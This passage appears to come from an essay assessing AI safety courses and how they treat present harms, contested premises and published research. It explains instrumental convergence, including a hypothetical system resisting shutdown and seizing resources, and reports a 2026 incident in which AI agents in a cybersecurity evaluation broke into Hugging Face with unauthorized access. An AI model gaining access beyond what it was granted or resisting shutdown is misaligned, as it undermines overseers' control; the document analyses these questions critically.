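| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
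| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one result clearly suggests that they distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead. Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

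Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. A writer sympathetic to AI safety goes further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, taking the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

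Reading the experiment's five headlines takes a few minutes, whereas participants in the early 2023 alignment course spent about four hours a week on it for months. Respondents could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a student can't spend the same two hours reading about both. Häggström's pool of attention may grow for the public, but course organisers fix the reading time in advance, so every reading on catastrophe displaces something. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which would force a choice, but their published analysis concentrates on the ratings.

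Careers are similar, because most people have one job at a time. If BlueDot's 2022 course diverted anyone from AI ethics, they were most likely among the 20 people who moved into AI safety without having planned to. BlueDot Impact didn't say how many of them had been heading for work on present harms. The number is probably small, but so is the AI ethics field. Those who had already planned to work on AI safety may have chosen it after similar reading before the course.

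There is also some evidence that discussing present harms would help BlueDot make its case. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They work for organisations with an interest in campaigning, and BlueDot's applicants are more interested in the subject than the public is. But the Finnish data scientist also preferred the book that explained the danger through recommendation engines.

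### A course with ethics in its title

One option is to teach AI safety and AI ethics together, as the Center for AI Safety appears to have done in its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*. The course was free, online and open to people without technical knowledge. It ran from July to October 2024, with nine weeks of readings and discussion and four weeks for a project, at about five hours a week. The Center said the course was broader in scope than other safety courses because it covered malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement (people becoming too dependent on AI) as well as loss of control. Participants could use the project to criticise claims about AI safety that they disagreed with.

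The course covers many topics, but most of them concern advanced AI. In its textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks explains that he had to leave things out. He says many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, are "already well-addressed by others", so the book concentrates on the new risks that advanced systems pose. These risks could be large and sometimes irreversible. Jones made nearly the same argument for BlueDot.

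The contents list supports this. The section on fairness covers what bias is, where it comes from, how to define fairness, and how to reduce bias. It takes up 11 of about 490 pages, or 2%. With the parts on inequality, access to AI and legal liability, the total is about 20 pages, or 4%. Privacy, surveillance, copyright and the people who label data do not appear in any heading, although some may come up in examples.

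The word "ethics" in the title mostly refers to how people should direct AI systems once they have made them safe, rather than to present harms. Hendrycks spends 41 pages on wellbeing, preferences, happiness, social welfare and moral uncertainty, which is close to the "technical moral philosophy" that Jones listed among the omissions from BlueDot's alignment course. The book has fairly little for the researcher who wrote to Edinburgh.

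The projects participants chose fit this pattern. The Center for AI Safety lists three best projects from spring 2025, on how far to trust benchmark scores, helping insiders to ensure AI safety, and the prospects for centralising computing power in China. A newer version of the course on the online learning site Coursera is even shorter. Hendrycks divides it into what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance.

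The Duke course may be a better model for combining safety and ethics, though it starts from the ethics side. Its central themes include alignment, bias and justice, and it covers older classifiers and risk models as well as generative AI. But students read extensively in the research literature and carry out original projects, which is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job and five hours a week to study.

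### Giving long-term risk a share and not the whole

Loi and colleagues take a position between the Edinburgh researcher's six requests and changing the subject entirely. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter, but rejects AGI as the sole focus. In their view, current work on accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other. That becomes impossible when one side puts existential risk in a separate category of importance, because no present problem can then compete with it.

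They also suggest a route from present harms to catastrophe. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, weaker democracies could fail to coordinate, and states that can't coordinate might be unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this route is about as plausible as misalignment but gets far less attention from longtermists, though they admit that the argument about such blind spots needs empirical research. The proposed route gives BlueDot a reason to teach present harms even if it still cares most about catastrophe. *AGI Strategy* already has an option on gradual disempowerment, a related idea.

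Another of their arguments fits the courses less well. They say that long-term risks are convenient for AI companies, because worrying about them doesn't threaten current business models or returns. But BlueDot's 2023 governance unit had readings on why governments should monitor AI development and how to verify agreements about large training runs, which would be inconvenient for companies planning such runs.

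A session could draw on AlgorithmWatch's own work. The organisation develops assessments of how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights. It also tested chatbots before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise regional candidates properly. Participants could repeat a small version of that test in an hour. BlueDot's technical course already covers how to evaluate a model, and this exercise would teach the same skill using a harm that affects voters now.

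The easiest place to add material on present harms is probably the harm unit of *AGI Strategy*, where participants already choose among four dangers. A fifth option on harms from systems in use would take no time from anyone who chose another, but the people who chose it would mostly be those who already cared about the subject. A short case in the common material would reach everyone, but BlueDot would have to cut something or ask participants for more time.

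## Whether contested premises are taught as settled

The case for spending most of a course on catastrophe depends on several claims about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and informed people dispute most of these claims. A teacher can reasonably build eight weeks on a contested premise if students know it is contested, but critics say they often don't know.

### The chain of premises

Readings differ from course to course, but the argument usually runs like this:

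1. AI systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work may arrive soon.
2. These systems will pursue goals, making plans and acting on them without someone directing each step.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power.
4. Developers can't reliably give a system the goals they intend.
5. If a powerful system has the wrong goals, people could lose control of it and never get it back.

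The step about power is called instrumental convergence. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of cutting delivery times, and the system can plan years ahead. More money, more computers and access to rival firms' schedules would all help. The system can't cut delivery times if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it also has a reason to prevent both, even without malice or a fear of death. The same things would be useful to a system with the goal of curing malaria or collecting stamps, which is why very different goals are said to "converge" on them.

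Courses often teach the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. The paper-clip argument in a Finnish data scientist's university course in effect contradicted this thesis. The usual reply is that a system can know what people want without wanting it too.

The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are about what is possible or rational, and neither describes what training produces. Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a system that searches for the best possible plan over a long period. A system that books a flight and stops, or that treats its permissions as fixed, has much weaker reasons to gather power. So someone can accept instrumental convergence and still doubt that it will matter.

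The chain is also only as strong as all its steps together. Suppose a student gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Another student agrees about four of the steps but thinks there is only a 10% chance that such systems would seek power:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 4%

These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how disagreement about one step can change the conclusion eightfold. They also leave out dangers that don't depend on every step in the chain. For example, a small group could use perfectly obedient AI to stage a coup, even if nobody got the AI's goals wrong.

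Some courses follow the chain of premises almost step by step. The summer 2026 curriculum of MIT AI Alignment starts with timelines, moves to the two kinds of misalignment, and then covers instrumental convergence and power-seeking under threat models. BlueDot Impact's older alignment course assigned a reading on instrumental convergence from *Superintelligence* and, in its second unit, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* In that report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separates the premises and assigns a probability to each, so readers can see which ones they disagree with.

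### What BlueDot hedges and what it doesn't

BlueDot's written material is more careful than its critics tend to suggest. In his December 2024 essay, Jones starts with "we think" and calls radically transformative AI "a realistic possibility within 10 years". He defines this as a system that increases innovation tenfold, or something equivalent. He usually avoids the term AGI because people's preconceptions about it lead to unproductive arguments.

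| Premise | Jones's wording | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI may come soon | "a realistic possibility within 10 years" | "We think", "possibility" |
| It will pursue goals | Such systems "will likely" do so | "likely" |
| Most goals give reasons to seek power | Not stated | None |
| Developers can't reliably set the goals | "We don't know how to make sure they're pursuing objectives we want" | None |
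| The result could be irreversible | Catastrophic risks "are often irreversible" | "often" |

Jones goes straight from systems that pursue "incorrect or harmful objectives" to the "gradual or sudden loss of human control over the world", leaving out instrumental convergence, the argument that usually connects the two. This gap, in the middle row, matters more than any missing hedge such as "likely". Without that argument, a system with slightly wrong goals might just be a bad product, which its owner would stop using.

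Hedging the premise about goals doesn't fix another problem, which is that the argument uses "goal" in two senses. Jones expects systems to pursue objectives partly because developers already design them to work towards goals, "even if that is just predicting the next word". Every language model has a goal in that sense, but the later argument needs goals that involve long-range plans and a tendency to get around obstacles. He supports the premise about autonomy with the history of banking software, which first gave staff information, then helped them act, and now lets customers check a balance with no staff involved. That is a good example of automation, but people don't worry that online banking has goals of its own.

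In his defence, Jones calls these points "basic assumptions", which many introductions don't do. He ends by calling reducing catastrophic AI risk "one of humanity's most crucial challenges" without qualification, but this doesn't contradict his cautious opening, because even a modest chance of a billion deaths could be a crucial challenge.

Headings and advertising lose more of the caution. The page for *AGI Strategy* promises to explain why the shift to AGI "could be one of the most consequential periods" people have lived through, which hedges how much the transition will matter but assumes it will happen. BlueDot Impact adds four quotations from leaders, including the heads of Google and Anthropic, and all four express concern or predict very rapid progress. An alignment session is titled "Building AI safely is hard", although one of its assigned readings is called *Why alignment could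 be hard with modern deep learning*. BlueDot Impact's 90-minute beginners' course, *Future of AI*, comes with a certificate showing that the holder understands AI's "current capabilities and future trajectory", although nobody understands that trajectory well enough to justify the certificate.

BlueDot's own article on timelines does better at showing students that people disagree about when AGI will arrive. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *BlueDot Narrated*, writes that "most experts agree that AGI is possible" and that it will have transformative consequences, then calls the date "a subject of live debate", with estimates ranging from a couple of years to more than two decades.

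BlueDot Impact's governance course has a unit called "Contested Questions in AI Governance". Its questions include how to handle models whose weights anyone can download, and when, if ever, to slow frontier development and who should do it. These are real disputes, but they are about what to do. Another question in the unit is how to handle "catastrophic dual-use capabilities", which leaves students no room to dispute whether such capabilities are coming.

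### A "very particular worldview"

One critic within effective altruism, who had spent several years around AI safety people, thinks the problem goes deeper than wording. In 2025 the critic posted a rough draft on the movement's forum, after the organisers had invited unpolished posts in *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)* (2025), and admitted that it was based on impressions.

One critic accepts that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are logical in theory, but objects that people go on to assume they are true in practice. The critic argues that instrumental convergence requires a system that optimises strongly, and that the AI systems of the time behaved nothing like that. Once people assume AGI is the central concern, the rest of the argument follows easily, and each new benchmark score looks like evidence of danger. In the critic's view, though, a score is weak evidence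 of a capability, and a capability is weak evidence of actual harm. When someone outside this worldview isn't frightened by a chart of these scores, insiders conclude that the person hasn't thought about it seriously.

In the draft's account, newcomers learn this from senior people in the field. People who feel the urgency are more likely to join, and those who stay become senior, choose the research topics and give out grants. This can happen without anyone suppressing sceptics.

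A commenter who works on AI safety outside effective altruism replied that the description didn't fit the people at a large conference that February. They talked about catastrophe as likely enough to worry about and work on, not as nearly certain, and they also cared about inequality, war, pandemics and climate change. The writer agreed and limited the claim to AI safety people within effective altruism. A newcomer wondered whether policy work might be different, since it needs concrete pathways to harm. The writer answered that these pathways are more detailed but still tend to centre on a misaligned AGI.

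I think the reply about probabilities only partly answers the objection.

Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still take instrumental convergence for granted in reaching that figure. Another criticism in the draft is that the field is concrete about how AGI arrives but vague about how it would hurt anyone. This fits the courses less well, since BlueDot Impact assigned articles on bioterrorism and AI-enabled coups, along with *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for its session on mapping threats.

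People can come to believe an assumption by discussing it, even if no one argues for it. The BlueDot participant who found escalation inevitable had been discussing what would happen if someone suddenly released a human-level agent. After three sessions, the participant's estimate of the chance of doom had risen from 10% to 50%. The exercise could show that such a release would be hard to manage, but it offered no evidence that one was likely. These are one person's informal estimates, and the other two sessions may have contributed to the increase.

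Neel Nanda describes the same process from the inside. He took AGISF on his way to becoming an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. In Nanda's *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he recounts how his reasons grew from "AGI seems scary" into a detailed story about training, hidden goals and power. He then lists what he was still taking partly on trust:

- that AGI will arrive at all
- that it will come from deep learning
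- that training can produce systems with goals of their own
- that such systems have an incentive to seek power

He deferred to others on most of the chain, even though he was working on the problem full time. He thinks whether AGI is an existential risk is a harder question than most doctoral topics, so students on a short course will have to defer to someone too. He worries about information cascades, in which Alice persuades him, and then Bob, who doubted Alice alone, gives in because two people now agree. He advises anyone introducing the field to make clear which beliefs are controversial and which ones they hold on trust, and a facilitator could do this in five minutes.

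### AI as a normal technology

The strongest rival view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the word to describe AI now, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that we "can and should remain in control of". They don't think staying in control will take drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

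Much of the argument is about how quickly AI will have its effects. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan separates AI methods from applications and adoption, and expects even transformative effects to unfold slowly. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, he uses programming as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Extremely personalised software might come once people have adapted. A better model speeds up the first stage, but firms still have to build a reliable product, and their customers have to change how they work.

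A student could therefore accept that models are improving very fast and still reject the conclusion of an introductory course. The view also suggests an answer to the premise about power. People give a machine access gradually, and they are unlikely to put a system in charge of a power station if it ignores its instructions when handling invoices.

Some people who are very worried about AI accept part of this. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, told Robert Wiblin that even an extremely intelligent system in a data centre might lack what it needs to transform the economy right away.

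The picture is weakest where AI can have effects before customers adopt it, since AI companies can use their own models for research as soon as they have trained them. The argument about access also assumes that AI systems have only the access people give them.

### When it might arrive

Forecasts of AI can go out of date quickly. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers thought that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although models could arguably do it already. Between the two surveys, their median date for "high-level machine intelligence", the surveys' nearest equivalent to AGI, moved 13 years earlier. The researchers' late forecasts for coding are a reason not to treat their median as a safe guide, though they don't prove that the researchers' other forecasts are also too late.

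Narayanan would conclude less from the coding example. He argues that tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful, so a model can beat a forecast by years without bringing the economic effects much closer.

The two sides disagree about what a good forecast looks like. In a debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* project asked Kapoor for his own account of how the future would go. Kapoor and Narayanan later replied that scenario forecasting is meaningful only within their opponents' worldview, and that they go into detail only where they think they can. A course therefore can't just compare the two sides' scenarios, because one side rejects forecasting by scenario.

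Ord's median date is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. He can't rule out its arrival within the next nine months, and he warns that broad uncertainty doesn't justify picking the most convenient date.

Jones's "realistic possibility within 10 years" is consistent with Ord's forecast. The ten years end in 2034, four years before Ord's median, and Ord clearly considers earlier dates possible. A facilitator who told a group that AGI will arrive by 2030 would be claiming much more than Jones does.

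### What the Hugging Face attack showed

BlueDot Impact now lists a session on "Responding to the Hugging Face incident" in the opening unit of its *AGI Strategy* course. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

During a task, the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it is some evidence for part of the chain. The forum critic's remark that AI systems behave nothing like strong optimisers is also harder to defend now.

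But a break-in during a test doesn't by itself show that agents are trying to gain lasting power. Cybersecurity evaluations already involve tasks close to breaking into computers, and an agent that exceeds a task's limits isn't necessarily trying to keep the access it gains. To support the stronger premise, investigators would need to find agents gathering general-purpose resources or resisting shutdown when neither helped with their task.

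Narayanan and Kapoor's readers could fairly call it a serious security failure, with the usual remedies of better isolation and monitoring. But their view also has to change a little, since these agents gained access that no one had granted them.

The order of sessions affects what students make of the attack. They meet it in Unit 1, study loss of control in Unit 3, and reach a session called "Examining the objections" towards the end of Unit 4. By then they have had weeks to absorb the most vivid example in the course.

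### The philosophy department's course

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) gives the full reading list for a course on AI risk, taught in autumn 2023 to students from many subjects who had no background in AI. The lecturer wanted an alternative to AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) that combined AI safety with philosophy and the social study of science, and planned to recommend AGISF near the end of the course.

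The reading list had four readings by Bostrom and others by Yudkowsky, Soares, Ord and MacAskill, all closely associated with AI risk or longtermism. Students also read work from outside that circle, including a taxonomy of the risks from language models, the science scholar Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility, and Daniel Dennett on why machine consciousness is the wrong question. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* examined one premise of the case for AI risk, but none of the required readings was a well-known attack on the case as a whole.

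One commenter, who expected to side with the lecturer over the critics at least 80% of the time, asked whether students would learn that some people disagree vigorously. The commenter said students should be able to distinguish uncontroversial facts, claims the lecturer is confident of but colleagues might find crazy, and best guesses. The commenter doubted they could, because nearly all the required reading had an "LW-ish EA-ish" perspective (LessWrong and effective altruism).

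Another person suggested teaching the controversy and assigning pieces by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. Others thought the available criticism was too poor to assign. One suggested having students reason about bad arguments as an exercise but thought too much of this "feels like gloating". Someone else wanted less material from the effective altruism community and more technical work on alignment and forecasting, though most of that work would also have come from that community.

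The people who called the criticism poor had some support. In the fuller copy of *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, a commenter quotes an essay on superintelligence whose writer couldn't find a sceptical work as deep as the best arguments for extraordinary risk. The essay recommends three short pieces: one by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one by Katja Grace, and one by David Krueger. The commenter describes Grace and Krueger as more like AI safety people playing devil's advocate than harsh critics.

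Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed AI risk as "very fringe". This helps explain the scarcity, since people seldom write careful rebuttals of ideas they think are silly. In 2023 a lecturer could fairly say that the best opponents hadn't written much, but that is no longer a fair excuse now that Narayanan and Kapoor have published their essay.

### Three questions to ask of a unit

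A course teaches a premise as settled if it fails most of these:

- Do the teachers state the premise as an assumption?
- Do they assign its best opponent, in the opponent's own words, as required reading?
- Can a student reject the premise and still complete the exercises?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales says he will "mostly take it as an assumption" that AI systems seek power and gain a lot of it, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. In a footnote, he notes that many people are sceptical and quotes LeCun calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Flagging the assumption and the disagreement takes only two sentences, and it separates power-seeking from losing control, which courses often treat as one claim. The designer of an alignment course takes a similar approach in *About This Course* (2024). Half of that course uses idealised models of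 powerful AI, partly so that students can "poke at the assumptions" and see whether the conclusions change.

Aalborg University presents *AI as Normal Technology* and the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects very rapid progress, as opposing worldviews. Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, an annotated law casebook, includes Grace's counterarguments. In a note beside them, an annotator suggests making Grace's article required and demoting another.

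The exercises are the easiest part to overlook. In one exercise from the same casebook, groups list the factors, actors and actions that affect the threat of losing control of AI. A student who thinks the threat is negligible has to pretend otherwise to fill in the sheet. BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI* has a similar problem. The last unit's exercise is "Your AI Safety Action Plan", and only people who complete every exercise get the certificate.

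Unit 2 of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, on what drives AI progress, is a fair place to apply all three. The premise is that AI progress will soon speed up dramatically. In the early 2026 version, the required readings for the session called "Intelligence Explosion" were *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence* and an article on how even "long" timelines have become short. The material on AI as a normal technology was optional.

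The following session was much better, and because of it the unit did present the premise as open. The session's title was a question, "Will AI progress accelerate even faster?", and BlueDot Impact required a reading on unresolved debates, one on why people disagree about dates, and *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*.

The course only partly presented the strongest opposing case. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* were both optional, so students short of time would have read the alarming essays in full and met the sceptics mainly through a piece on what the two camps have in common. That piece is useful, but it is a poor substitute for the sceptics' own arguments.

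In the exercises, a participant could answer "no" to the session's question and carry on. Disagreeing became harder later, when participants chose a pathway to harm and made a plan to contribute. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could still plan to work on pandemics, but someone who rejected most of the chain would have had little they could honestly write. BlueDot could fix the reading list without adding reading time by requiring *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* and making one of the three essays in the session before it optional.

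## How the courses compare with published research and expert opinion

A course can be open about its premises and still misdescribe the field. BlueDot promised its 2024 applicants a conceptual map of the field, which can now be checked against several accounts written by others. Researchers have reviewed the literature, counted papers by topic, traced who writes with whom, and interviewed people who work on AI safety. Their accounts differ a good deal, mostly because they started from different ideas of what belongs in the field.

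### What researchers publish as AI safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the broadest picture in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of academic papers for work that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and ended the search on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by working outwards from 11 influential ones. After excluding papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use, they had 383 left, about one in seven.

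They sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest covered noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on corrupted images or learns from wrongly labelled examples. The next largest covered the lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a model makes its decisions. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included some papers on existential risk and mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or hijack their own reward.

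Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older engineering work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They think presenting it mainly as a project about existential risk may exclude researchers who came to safety in other ways, mislead the public, and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

Compared with this review, BlueDot's early 2023 alignment course seems to introduce only a small part of the field. It had no week on noisy data or on models that fail when conditions change. Hendrycks's machine learning safety course is closer to the review, since robustness is one of the course's four areas. But the review searched for the word "robust" and left out most preprints and the online forums, where people worried about AGI do much of their writing. Many of the blog posts on BlueDot's reading lists were therefore ineligible,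 while a paper on mislabelled training data could be included. The review is good evidence that a lot of research with safety aims has nothing to do with AI takeover, but much weaker evidence about what researchers who do worry about takeover are working on.

A newer and much larger count uses nearly the opposite definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. They deliberately used the narrow definition of safety found in AI companies' own frameworks, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put work on the robustness of ordinary models in a separate class. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (6.0%).

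Even on this definition, few of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about catastrophe:

| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Governance and policy | 28 | 1.3% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together | 28 | 1.3% |

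These numbers do little to support the theorists who complained about BlueDot's syllabus. Ngo's late 2022 curriculum gave agent foundations about 4% of the reading time, more than twice its share of the conference papers. The theorists could fairly answer that much of their work appears on forums and never at conferences. Conference counts may miss work on other young topics in the same way. AI control is one of the five areas in *Technical AI Safety*, yet Silva and Oduro found only two papers mainly about it.

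A course with the conferences' proportions would spend about a third of its time on interpretability and hardly any on governance, which took up 12% of the early 2023 course. None of the critics asks for this. Conferences favour work that researchers can measure (94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics), but beginners may need other material, such as an explanation of why people worry about AI.

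Silva and Oduro mainly examined whose harm counts. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 mention race, and none names Black communities. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that the field's definition determines in advance whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias.

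This result comes partly from their instructions to the model, which were to class social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the wording of abstracts in every class. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. The other 251 included studies of safety measures, some of which found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training harm speakers of African American English. These studies could be assigned in a course on alignment.

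### Two communities with overlapping problems

The safety and ethics literatures may have more in common than their vocabularies suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. For the safety papers, they kept the 383 from their earlier review and added 1,397 from labs, research groups and individual researchers, up to July 2025. The additions include many preprints missing from the review, but the sample still has no blog posts.

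Software compared the words in the two sets. Then one of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels from a long list of risks and remedies. The researcher did this once with the list for the paper's own field and once with the lists for both fields together, so an ethics paper could be labeled with a "safety" risk.

Ethics papers concentrate on discrimination and often involve the people affected in the research, which safety papers almost never do. Work on self-improving systems and on AI agents that collude appears mainly in safety papers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including models that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often want the same thing for different reasons. Ethics researchers want a model's decisions explained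 so that people can hold someone responsible after a failure, while safety researchers want the explanation to prevent the failure.

The language of safety abstracts has also moved closer to that of ethics abstracts over the years. This may reflect a real convergence, or researchers may now be using the same chatbots to polish their prose, a possibility Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

They also sort the ways in which people handle the tension between the fields. The sorting depends on how directly people engage with the disagreement and whether anything constructive comes of it:

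| Mode | What people do | Engage with the disagreement? | Integrate the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Yes | No |
| Disengagement | Avoid the comparison and stick to "technical work" | No | No |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues but keep separate agendas | Rarely | Only on the surface |
| Critical bridging | Map the disagreement and work on shared problems | Yes | Where possible |

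BlueDot's position best fits the third row, coexistence. Jones argued that other courses already teach present harms, and the paper's example of coexistence is a similar division of labour, with one group working on fairness and the other on alignment. This is a mild criticism, since coexistence avoids conflict and lets each group get on with its work. But according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, it also means that problems on the boundary get overlooked and each side reinvents the other's ideas.

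A course could make some connections between AI ethics and safety without adding a week. In a session on interpretability, a group might first ask whether an explanation of a lending model would help a rejected applicant appeal, and then whether the same technique could reveal a hidden goal. The answers would probably differ, and working out why would teach participants something about both interpretability and ethics.

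Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging from the start, and they deliberately set aside conflicts in which one side can gain only if the other loses. Competition for reading time on a short course is a conflict of this kind.

Safety and ethics researchers share problems but haven't done much work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then linked people who had written papers together, keeping only the 4,564 with at least two papers in the set.

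Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship ties joined two people from the same field. Their separate figures for the two fields imply that, out of every 100 ties, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If authors had paired up without regard to field, roughly half of the ties would have crossed between fields. The gap is therefore real, but it may not be unusual, since people mostly write with colleagues. Roytburg and Miller compared their network only with randomised versions of itself, so their results can't show whether safety and ethics are further apart than two ordinary branches of machine learning. The fields also overlap within many authors' own work, as just over half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields in their papers.

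Roytburg and Miller's main evidence that the connection between the two communities is fragile is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the communities, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few prolific authors would hold almost any network of this shape together. The paper's measure of reach is more convincing. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

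They acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show what researchers read. A safety researcher could know the ethics literature well without ever having a co-author from that field. Still, a course designer who asks colleagues what to assign will probably hear mostly about work from one side, even if no one decides to exclude the other.

### Seventeen people from inside the field

Most papers don't discuss the overall danger from AI, so they can't show what researchers believe about it. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He heard more opposition to the standard views than he expected, and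 came to think the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer.

Takeover by a misaligned system was the most common disaster scenario. Seven respondents accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. One of them, Alex Turner, argued that language models usually grasp what people mean, so the old picture of AI as a genie that misreads every wish no longer fits. He thought an AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules could destroy the trust that banks, courts and restaurants depend on.

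They also disagreed about the technology. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time with some additions, and four expected something quite different.

McLean warns that these numbers include only the people who brought a view up, so the eight who neither accepted nor rejected the takeover story may have talked about something else. His sample was also selective. Everyone in it was at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential AI safety organisation that several respondents criticised. He invited some of its staff, but none was available. Because the sample lacked outright sceptics and anyone from MIRI, informed opinion probably varies more than he found.

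The answers about mistakes are the most useful for judging the courses:

- nine people thought the community relied too much on long theoretical arguments
- eight thought it too insular
- six thought it communicated badly with the wider world
- five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, given that worries about safety had helped to found them
- four saw too little independent thought
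- three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, though one supported a pause
- three said the community had neglected the public and government policy

Much of this repeats what outsiders say about the courses. Two of the eight who complained of insularity said AI safety people had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. Adam Gleave pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a great test of whether anyone can align it. Two others wanted more contact with universities, and another two thought researchers with computing and maths backgrounds undervalued other disciplines.

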